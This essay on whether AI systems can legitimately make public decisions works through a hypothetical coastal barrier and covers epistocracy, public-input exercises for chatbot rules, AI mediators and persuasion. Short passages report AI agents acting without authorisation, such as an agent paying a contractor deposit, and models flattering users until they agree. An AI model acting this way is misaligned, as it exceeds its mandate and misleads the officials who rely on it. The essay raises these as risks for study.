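An advisory system can also end up making the decisions if officials stop questioning it. A minister who rejects the system's ranking will have to explain herself if a town then floods, whereas following it would give her an excuse. The public body could test for this by slipping 20 deliberately flawed recommendations into a batch of 200. If officials approve 18 of the flawed ones, the system is in effect deciding, whereas catching 18 would show that they still treat its output as advice.

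### Why reliability matters more for a machine

Governments already rely on tired and prejudiced people, but Lazar and Manuali give reasons to hold computers to a higher standard. One is that human mistakes are easier to escape. If 1,000 caseworkers each wrongly reject 5% of applicants for different reasons, someone rejected by one will probably succeed with another, whereas a single model may reject the same 5% every time. Similarly, governments with separate forecasting models are less likely to miss a crisis together. Another reason is that people can hold a human official to account.

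Reliability isn't enough to make an AI legitimate. An official who enforced apartheid without error made it worse. An AI that reliably applied an unjust weighing of interests would also make the injustice worse, and it would never have the doubts that sometimes lead officials to resign or leak documents.

### Whether those who know best should rule

The American philosopher Jason Brennan rejects the idea that everyone affected should have an equal say. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he compares voters to a jury. He argues that just as a defendant shouldn't go to prison because jurors ignored the evidence, citizens shouldn't have to live under laws chosen by voters who know nothing about those laws. Political power is power over other people, so he thinks those people have a right to have it used competently.

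Brennan considers several forms of *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know more. In one, everybody votes and takes a quiz on basic political facts. Statisticians then estimate how the public would have voted if everyone had answered every question correctly, and the government acts on the estimate. The proposal was for ordinary statistics, but an AI would be an obvious way to make the estimate.

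Richard Arneson, another American philosopher, argues that political equality matters only if it leads to just results. Suppose an AI system would raise South to North's standard of living, but voters in both places would vote against it. On Arneson's view, the system could be a more legitimate ruler than the voters. This will seem wrong to anyone who thinks an equal say is itself something people in South are owed.

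Many older traditions also judge rulers by what they achieve. Thomas Hobbes thought subjects owed obedience to any sovereign who kept them safe, even a conqueror. The Confucian philosopher Mencius, in the fourth century BC, held that a king had to secure his people's livelihood. Asked whether a minister might kill his king, he answered that a notorious tyrant was a mere outcast, no longer a king, when his subjects killed him. In *Confucian Perfectionism* (2013), the Hong Kong philosopher Joseph Chan argues that authority exists to serve the people's well-being, but that a good relationship between rulers and ruled also needs the people's willing acceptance. He would combine an elected chamber with one whose members are chosen for ability and character.

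These traditions seriously challenge the view that elections are the only possible source of legitimacy, but they don't give an AI system the right to choose the barrier. People can see within a few years whether a government that bases its authority on rising incomes has raised them, but nobody will know for 50 years whether the barrier was the better choice. Mencius also left the people a way to remove a failed king, though a bloody one, and an AI system that a whole state depended on might be harder to remove.

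Estlund's reply to expert rule is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Brennan and Arneson can ask the same question about a majority, which also gives orders to people who disagree with it. Estlund thinks the difference is that an equal vote doesn't depend on anyone's claim to be wiser, while any list of the wise will be open to reasonable objection. The people who pass a knowledge test might share a bias that does more harm than their knowledge does good, and nobody can be sure of having found all such biases.

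That objection may still apply to a language model, even though a model belongs to no class or nation. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that a model trained on the words of people from every social position might offer a "view from everywhere". He recognises that the model may merely average its training text or repeat the values of the institutions that produced it. The company that trains the model also has financial interests, including in how it is taxed.

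A good record of predicting floods is a reason to trust a system's next forecast, but no record can show how much extra weight South's gains deserve. Expertise is therefore a much better argument for letting a system estimate the barrier's effects than for letting it choose between North and South.

Steingrüber and Baum mention that experts could still give each moral theory a probability and choose the option with the highest expected value. Suppose an expert divides her confidence between the plain sum and the prioritarian sum of −1/*w*, and treats a small gain at level 7 as equally valuable under both. She then chooses the barrier if she gives the plain sum more than about a 15% chance of being right. This is a reasonable way for her to make up her own mind, but someone in South who gives the plain sum a 5% chance can ask why the decision should rest on the expert's probabilities.

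The case for experts is stronger in an emergency. The philosopher Fabienne Peter argues that legitimacy doesn't depend only on respect for citizens' will, and asks what follows when an elected government fails to protect its people from climate change. If engineers agreed that a dam would burst on Friday and parliament had not met, most people would want somebody to order an evacuation. Democracies have limited, temporary emergency powers for such cases. The barrier differs because there is time to vote and the dispute is partly about fairness.

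### When the majority is wrong

Authorisation can't make every decision acceptable. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley imagines a town, 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where residents vote on everything that gets built. The Muslims want to buy land for a mosque and will probably lose the vote. Neuman similarly argues that if most people support a discriminatory policy, a model that reflects their preferences will produce answers that support it too, but the policy's popularity wouldn't make it just.

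Both examples show that authorisation isn't sufficient, but the argument is only that it is necessary. A town can protect religious freedom in its constitution and still let people vote on the budget. Masley is also worried about a different demand, that private chatbots should reflect majority opinion. He warns its supporters that such a chatbot would be more conservative than they expect and unsure about evolution. A company can reasonably let its chatbot disagree with the public about evolution, but that doesn't entitle the company to overrule the public on how to spend taxes.

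In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose protecting AI from bad majorities by training it to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful whatever people prefer. An honest system would tell the public body if the barrier was likely to break, even if officials and voters didn't want to hear it. But these standards don't determine whether North or South should get the money, and Kazeev and Phan treat the choice between contested goals as a legitimate trade-off that should be left open.

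Somebody also has to choose the protections and the voting rules. Steingrüber and Baum call this a bootstrapping problem, because people may reasonably reject even the assumption that votes should be free and equal. No procedure can authorise itself. Existing democracies have never solved this problem, but they let people challenge and amend the rules, which a company doesn't do when it writes and updates a model's rules on its own.

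### How far present systems fall short

It is hard to build a system that reliably weighs people's interests without defining what it should weigh. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. A system built this way could follow its training perfectly and still misjudge people's welfare and their values.

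AI agents also sometimes act without authorisation, and Ahmed and colleagues list this among the harms that have increased as language models have spread. The public body might ask an agent to compare the two projects, give it access to the accounts to check the costs, and then find that the agent had paid a deposit to the barrier's contractor. Other agents' unauthorised actions don't show how often this one would exceed its instructions, but they are a good reason not to give it access to the accounts.

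An AI can also fail less visibly, by flattering its users. Kazeev and Phan argue that people reward agreement more consistently than correction, so training models on people's approval teaches them to agree. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that had become too flattering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say the withdrawal only partly dealt with the problem, because the incentives that produced it remain. If a minister who favours the barrier keeps asking whether its benefits might be larger than first estimated, the system may eventually agree with her.

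These faults matter less when the system has less discretion. If the public body has already chosen the plain sum and published every figure, a program that adds them up can be reliable and anyone can check it by hand, but in that case people, not the program, have done the weighing. The evidence against present systems is strongest for the proposal that relies on them most, in which a general-purpose model interprets what billions of people want and decides whose interests should give way.

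Authorisation is missing for a different reason. The companies that build the leading models write documents, sometimes called constitutions, that set out how a model should behave. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that a government that buys such a model also imports the developer's values. Suppose the document told the model to treat future people's welfare as equal to ours. The model would then use a pure rate of zero and recommend the barrier, whereas at 1.5% it would have recommended the transfer. Nobody in North or South would have voted on the rate, and many officials wouldn't know that anyone had chosen one. Better alignment wouldn't remove this problem, because the model would already be following its instructions.

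Governments can change a model's defaults by adding their own instructions, training the model further, or adapting one that is free to download. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think the danger is greatest for governments without the staff to do this, since they will probably keep the defaults. Some developers have also asked members of the public to help write the rules. This gives the public some say, but agreeing on how a chatbot should behave falls far short of authorising it to divide a budget.

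### Who belongs to the public

Authorisation by the people affected requires a list of who they are, and that list can decide the result. If everyone votes for the project that gives them more, the living are tied, because North's 10 million choose the barrier and South's 10 million choose the transfer. The 20 million future people would also choose the barrier, so counting them gives it a majority of 30 million to 10 million.

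A vote can't settle who should be on the list, because the result depends on who is already on it. If the living voted on whether to count future people, North would vote yes, because counting them would secure the barrier, and South would vote no, so they would tie again. If future people could also vote, they would win by 30 million to 10 million.

Philosophers have proposed two main principles for deciding who should have a say. The *all-affected principle* includes everyone whose interests a decision affects. This would cover future people and a foreign steelworker whose job depends on the barrier. The *all-subjected principle* includes only people the decision-maker can command. This would leave out the steelworker, and probably future people too, since today's public body can't tax or fine anyone in 2076. The all-subjected principle is easier to apply, but it gives no voice to people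 downstream when a country poisons a river at its border.

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey suggest in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. Each person in North would get 0.1 points more from the barrier than from the transfer, and each future person 0.3 more, for a combined stake of 7 million points. Each person in South would get 0.4 more from the transfer, for a combined stake of 4 million. The barrier wins by 3 million, the same as its lead under the plain sum. If people vote for their own interests, weighting votes by stakes always picks the option with the highest total, as the utilitarian rule does, so it can't neutrally settle a dispute between utilitarians and people who would give South priority.

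Future people also can't vote, so somebody would have to cast their votes for them. If an AI system did so by predicting what they will want, whoever ran it would control 20 million of the 40 million votes. If all those votes went to the barrier, every living person would have to oppose it just to force a tie. Including later generations would give the operator almost all the power, even though the rule was meant to include everyone. With five future generations of 20 million people each, the operator would control 100 million votes and the living only 20 million.

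Existing governments don't satisfy the all-affected principle either. A country that burns coal raises sea levels for people who can't vote in its elections, and a treasury that sets a discount rate decides how much weight to give people living in 2076. If a decision-maker needed authorisation from everyone it affects, no government would ever have been legitimate. A weaker version of the argument's third step is more plausible, in which a decision-maker needs authorisation only from the people it governs but owes everyone else protection from serious harm and reasons they could accept.

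In this form, the argument allows a national government to use AI within procedures its citizens control. Using an AI model instead of a spreadsheet would not make such a government treat foreigners and future people any worse. A single system that settled trade-offs for the whole world would be harder to defend. A farmer whose fields flood because of another country's coal can at least ask her own government to protest, bargain or retaliate, but she would lose that recourse if every government had handed the decision to the same system.

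## Procedures that give affected people a say

A company that surveys a thousand people about its chatbot and a country that holds a referendum can both say they consulted the public. We can tell the two apart by asking who took part, what they decided, whether the result bound anyone, and whether the participants could later take back any power they had granted.

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a scale for how much power an authority, such as a company or a ministry, hands to a democratic process. Suppose the public body draws lots to form an assembly of 100 residents of North and South, who will discuss the barrier and the transfer. On the *Democracy Levels* scale, the arrangement could take any of these forms:

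| Level | What the public body does |
|---|---|
| 0 | It decides alone |
| 1 | It asks the assembly for advice, then does as it likes |
| 2 | It carries out the assembly's decision unless it vetoes it under rules fixed beforehand |
| 3 | It must carry out the decision |
| 4 | It must also call an assembly whenever a project meets some condition, such as costing over £1 billion |
| 5 | It leaves democratic bodies to decide when assemblies meet and how they work |

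Up to level 3, the public body decides what, if anything, to ask the residents, so it could consult them about the barrier's colour without asking whether to build it. People can change the arrangement itself only at level 5.

A higher level isn't always better, because an ill-informed assembly could bind the public body to a terrible choice. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also ask how representative and well informed the participants are, whether the public body can commit itself, and whether the wider public accepts the process. Several of these researchers work for organisations that build or run such processes, but most existing processes score poorly on their scale.

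### Asking the public how a chatbot should behave

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited Americans to write rules for a chatbot. The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region, but left out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on a version of Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and insults, 275 statements remained.

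The researchers used software to sort the participants into two groups whose members tended to vote alike. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other that did, and kept statements that scored above about 0.72. If all 900 members of one group agreed with a statement but only 40 of the 100 members of the other did, it would score 0.4 and be dropped, despite having 94% support overall. This method protects a minority that votes as a bloc, but not one whose members are split between the two groups.

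Anthropic then trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own rules. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and mathematics tests. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe requests in a positive way instead of refusing them. But the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its rules, so the experiment is better evidence that using the public's rules did no harm than that the model followed them.

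The company and its partner also controlled the editing. For example, they dropped a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so. That was sensible, but the participants had no vote on it. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. They place the experiment between levels 0 and 1, and think it could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the results.

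OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, surveyed people in more countries and compared their views with the Model Spec, the rulebook for its models. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked possible answers to between 5 and 20 difficult requests. All could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the rulebook, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. OpenAI admits that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the rulebook, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the rules.

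Where people and the rulebook disagreed, researchers and AI models drafted changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers chose among them. Participants had no chance to say whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, but it rejected more tailored political content, which many participants wanted, and postponed a decision about erotica for adults.

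OpenAI may well have been right about the political content, since people had judged each answer on its own, without considering what would happen if millions of voters received personalised propaganda. But OpenAI had designed the survey that way. Explaining the danger and then asking again would have given the public a fairer chance to decide.

In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the participants' criteria for a good answer into scoring guides for 986 requests. They tested some of the guides on 982 people, who preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from chance. A shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria for each request, which leaves out some views. For a request about polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, it omits a criterion in the full guide that called for relevant Islamic context.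 Anyone can compare the two versions to see what is missing. OpenAI released the guides for measuring and debating model behavior and has not promised to follow them.

The Collective Intelligence Project now runs its own regular survey. Participants spend 15 to 60 minutes online discussing AI and answering questions, some submitted by companies and governments (Collective Intelligence Project, *Global Dialogues*). Seven rounds reached about 7,500 people in more than 60 countries, according to *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026). The project's *Democracy and AI* calls the results "the world's most representative signal" of what people want from AI.

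Hadfield and Konya measured how representative the rounds were. Their index is 1 if every group has the same share of the sample as of the world's population, and 0 if the sample and the population have no groups in common. The rounds averaged 0.99 for gender and 0.83 for continent, but only 0.34 for country, gender and age together, so about two-thirds of each sample would have to be replaced with people from other groups to match the world's population. No sample of 1,000 could match all 2,699 of those groups, but the best possible one would score about 0.79. Hadfield works for the Collective Intelligence Project, so this criticism is internal. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that people who answer online surveys think like others in their demographic group.

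In these dialogues, 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local representatives, but only 28% thought an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. The questions differ in more than one way, but the gap suggests that many people distinguish an AI's ability to make good decisions from its right to make them.

The organisation says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and others have used the findings, but it does not identify any resulting change to a model. It also invites partners to become a "committed audience", which means they promise to consider the public's views without committing to act on them.

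None of these exercises let the public decide whether a company should build a system at all. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes collective control over that first decision and over later ones, including what data to train a model on and what to train it to achieve.

### An AI that drafts a common statement

Most of these exercises combined separate answers. In deliberation people also hear one another's reasons and may change their minds, but it takes time and good mediators. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,700 people in Britain took part, in small groups that discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age.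 It works like this:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might suit the whole group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The group reads the winning statement, and each person writes a criticism of it.
6. The models use the criticisms to draft and select a revised statement, which the group then judges.

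People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The human mediators weren't professionals, so this is a modest result. Agreement within the groups also rose by about eight percentage points. The successful statements included dissenters' points while following the majority. Results were much the same with a representative sample of 200 people.

The third step relies on simulated people, who can be wrong in all the ways described earlier, but mistakes matter less here because real people criticise the result and can reject it. A more serious limitation is that nobody had promised to do anything with the statements.

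A statement can also win support by being vague. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of producing a common statement, using two language models to judge the results. No method was best both at representing the participants and at giving a policymaker something to act on. If everybody in North and South agreed to "protect the coast in a way that is fair to all", the public body would still not know which project to fund.

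*Generative social choice*, which Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues developed in a 2023 paper of that name, represents people's views with several statements instead of one. An AI writes a short list of statements and assigns each one to an equal share of the people. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 of them. The aim is that no 20 people could find a statement they would all rate at least 8 out of 10 when each of them rates their assigned statement below 8. The same must hold for any other rating in place of 8.

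The method looks for the statement and group of 20 people for which the group's lowest rating of the statement is highest. It assigns the statement to those 20 people, sets them aside, and repeats the search among the rest. To see why this works, suppose 20 people have the complaint above, and consider the first of them to receive a statement. All 20 were still waiting at that point, so the method could have given them the statement they all rate at 8 or more. It would have made a different choice only if everyone in the chosen group also rated their statement at 8 or more. The first person must therefore rate her statement at 8 or more, which contradicts the complaint.

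If a fifth of the families in South feared that the transfer would cause quarrels at home, and one statement expressed this well, at least one of those families would be guaranteed a statement it liked at least as much. A single consensus statement might have left them out. The guarantee depends on how well the AI finds the best statement and predicts people's ratings, so Fish and colleagues also tested the method on real opinions about personalised chatbots. Of 100 people, 93 felt mostly or perfectly represented by one of five statements. But the public body can't build five barriers, so it would still need a way to choose after reading the list.

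### When AI is better at persuading

An AI that can help people reach agreement may also be able to lead them to whatever conclusion its operator prefers. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it was not reliably more persuasive than a person.

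In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it as much as 51% more persuasive, a considerably larger gain than personalisation produced. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. If members of the assembly ask a chatbot about the barrier each evening, whoever trained it could shift the vote without addressing the assembly.

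Persuasion can be good, since people ought to change their minds when they hear good evidence. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, people talked to an AI that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. The Collective Intelligence Project reports research with Britain's AI Security Institute in which chatbots raised people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. Yet 47% of participants in Global Dialogues said chatbots made them feel more certain of what they already believed, so a chatbot could make an assembly either more divided or more united.

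The public body could test whether an AI mediator is steering people by giving two similar groups the same opinions but having the mediator start from a draft that favours the barrier in one group and the transfer in the other. If each group ended up supporting the draft it started with, the agreement would reflect the mediator's wording more than the members' reasons. The body could also keep the mediator's records for outsiders to inspect and let both sides question any factual claim.

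### Fifty thousand replies in two hours

Governments often invite anyone to comment on a policy, then struggle to read the replies. Britain's government has built an AI tool called Consult that identifies the main themes and sorts each reply under them. It first used Consult on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, where the tool found nearly the same themes as officials had. The government says Consult later sorted more than 50,000 replies to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

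That could free officials to think about the replies instead of filing them. But if the experts spent half a minute on each reply, they could check only about 2,600 in 22 hours, or one in 19. Suppose ten people had pointed out that the barrier would cut off a village's only road. If the tool filed their replies under "traffic", a random check of that size would miss all ten more than half the time. This matters more for a consultation than average accuracy, because a consultation is partly meant to discover problems that officials hadn't thought of.

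AI also makes it easier to write fake replies. In 2017, America's telecommunications regulator received about 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A single college student had sent over 7 million of them, using simple software. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health insurance for the poor. They made up more than half of all the comments, and people could not tell them from real ones. (He told the officials and withdrew them.)

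Suppose 10,000 real residents write to the public body, 6,000 for the transfer and 4,000 for the barrier. A contractor who hopes to build the barrier then adds 5,000 convincing fake letters, so the barrier leads by 9,000 to 6,000. Even if Consult sorts every letter correctly, its results could mislead the minister about what residents want.

Officials can reduce this danger by checking that each writer exists. They can also treat the letters as a source of arguments rather than counting them. Even real letters come from people with the time and interest to write, so their number isn't a good guide to public opinion. If the public body wants to measure opinion, it should ask a random sample of residents, since a contractor can't add people to a list someone else drew up.

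### People abroad and people not yet born

Random selection can work across borders too. In 2021, the organisers of the first Global Assembly used a lottery to choose 100 people from around the world. The lottery was weighted by population, so India and China each had more members than the whole of Europe. The members studied the climate crisis online, with interpreters, and presented a declaration at the United Nations climate summit in Glasgow. An evaluation led by the political scientist Nicole Curato found that ordinary people could deliberate well at this scale, but found little sign that they had influenced the negotiations. No government had agreed to consider the assembly's proposals. The assembly also had only one member for every 80 million people, so North and South together would have had a quarter of a seat.

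Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) mentions a global assembly on climate and food security that had just finished its international sessions, and sets out plans for a similar citizens' track on AI that would feed into United Nations talks. To achieve more than the assembly in Glasgow did, the AI track would need a government or agency that had promised to respond.

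Future people can't join an assembly, so some countries have appointed officials to speak for them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under a law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. The commissioner can review a body's decisions and make recommendations, but can't veto anything. The body must take reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or finds another way to reach the same goal. It must also publish its response.

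The best-known test of the office was a proposed motorway near Newport. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed it, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. Her opposition may have influenced the decision, but the first minister also cited the road's cost and the damage it would do to wetlands, and environmental groups had fought it for years. Such an office is also easy to abolish. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001, didn't replace him when his term ended in 2006, and later repealed the law.

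Future Design, a Japanese approach founded by the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, asks people to imagine that they belong to a later generation. In *Negotiating with the future* (2017), Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues had groups of three choose between more money for themselves and more for the groups that came after them. Only 28% of ordinary groups chose the option that was better for later groups, compared with 60% of groups in which one member was assigned to speak for the future.

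In 2015 the town of Yahaba tried this method in real planning, with some residents speaking as people living there in 2060. The town has since used it in its long-term plan, which shows that officials found it useful but not that it changed what they spent. The laboratory experiment is stronger evidence because it had a comparison group, but giving up a little money is much easier than giving up a hospital.

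The most widely backed statement on the subject is the United Nations' Declaration on Future Generations, which member states adopted in September 2024. Governments promised to take account of later generations and to meet in a few years to review their progress. The declaration is not legally binding and gives future people no representative with power over decisions. So far it is evidence of what governments are willing to say, which campaigners could cite when ministers neglect later generations.

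### Speaking for someone who is absent

An AI could also stand in for people who are absent. Low and colleagues tried this for living people on a public website called Habermolt. An AI agent interviews its user, writes a profile of her, and joins debates while she is away. It submits an opinion for her, ranks the proposed statements, and may write one of its own. She can edit or withdraw anything it has said, and a weekly email shows her the action most likely to have misrepresented her.

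The site had 159 agents when Low and colleagues examined it. Opinions that agents wrote unattended were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those they wrote after interviewing their users on the topic (0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 unattended opinions opened with the same phrase. The interview average comes from only 33 opinions, but the pattern fits the uniform answers of Pew's twins. Longer profiles didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

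When somebody proposes a new statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until the agent reconsiders it. A user on holiday may therefore count as lukewarm about a proposal she would hate. She can correct the ranking when she returns, which makes the agent her representative rather than just a guess about her views.

Nobody from 2076 can come back and fix anything. An AI stand-in for a future resident could still be useful, because it might raise questions that the living had overlooked, such as who will pay to make the barrier higher in 2090 or whether the next generation could take it down. Engineers and accountants could then look for the answers. For this purpose, the stand-in doesn't have to predict what any real person will think, just as Yahaba's residents didn't have to be right about life in 2060.

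An AI stand-in cannot authorise the barrier on future people's behalf, because predicting that someone would agree is not the same as getting her agreement. A child's guardian can make binding decisions for someone unable to consent, but her power comes from a law that living people made, a court can dismiss her, and the child may be able to sue her after growing up. An AI that spoke for the people of 2076 would also get its power from the living. They could reasonably let it speak first, demand a written answer, or delay a decision for six months, but giving it votes would mostly empower whoever ran it.

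For people in other countries, a stand-in is harder to excuse, because they are alive and somebody can ask them.

### Placing the procedures on the scale

Ovadya and colleagues rated Anthropic's experiment and the two Meta bodies in the next table. The other levels follow from their definitions.

| Procedure | Who took part | Who had the last word | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 American adults | Anthropic | Between 0 and 1 |
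| Collective alignment | About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries | OpenAI | 1 |
| Global Dialogues | About 1,000 people online in each round | Companies and governments that use the results | 1 at most |
| Consultation that uses Consult | Anyone who replies | Ministers | 1 at most |
| Global Assembly, 2021 | 100 people chosen by lottery | Governments at the summit | Between 0 and 1 |
| Future Design in Yahaba | Local residents | The town | 1 |
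| Meta's Community Forums on AI | A sample meant to represent the public | Meta | 1 |
| Meta's Oversight Board, on single posts | Appointed members | The board | 4 |

The Habermas Machine and generative social choice don't belong to a single level, because a ministry could use either method at level 1 or level 3. The Welsh commissioner's recommendations somewhat resemble level 2, because public bodies need a reason to depart from them, but one appointed official isn't a democratic process. Meta's Oversight Board has the most power in the table, but its designers didn't intend it to represent the public. Companies and governments seem more willing to be bound by a few people they appointed than by a cross-section of the public. They may fear that ordinary people will choose badly or choose something expensive.

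### Can a small assembly decide for everyone?

Suppose the public body moved its assembly of 100 residents up to level 3. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues against such arrangements in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). The residents resemble the public when they first meet, but after several weekends with engineers and economists they know things that other people don't. If they now favour the barrier while most residents of North and South still want the transfer, they no longer speak for the public. Everybody else would have to obey people they didn't choose and can't remove, for reasons they haven't heard. Lafont calls this blind deference, and thinks the only democratic solution is to persuade the rest of the public.

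Her objection applies even more strongly to an AI system, because the members of an assembly are at least citizens who will live with the result.

One reply is that people already defer to juries and elected politicians, but a jury applies existing law to a single case, and voters can remove politicians. The political scientist Hélène Landemore gives a better reply in *Open Democracy* (2020), where she argues that a lottery shares power equally and openly because everyone has the same chance to serve. But that chance is small in a large population. If North and South drew 100 new members a year from their 20 million people for 50 years, about one person in 4,000 would ever serve.

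An assembly can also advise voters instead of replacing them. In Ireland, 99 citizens chosen at random spent several months discussing the constitution's ban on abortion, and most voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason, at least in early pregnancy. Their vote was advisory (level 1). In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters supported removing the ban. That result was binding because only a referendum can change Ireland's constitution. In 2024, voters heavily rejected two amendments based on another assembly's work, though the government had changed some of the wording. Lafont does not object to assemblies like these, which prompt public debate but leave the decision to the public.

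The public body's assembly could likewise question the AI's forecasts, hear from someone who speaks for people living in 2076, and publish its reasons before North and South vote. Purely self-interested votes would tie, so the campaign would be about whether anyone in South would give up 0.4 points for people who don't exist yet, or anyone in North would give up a barrier for people who are worse off today.
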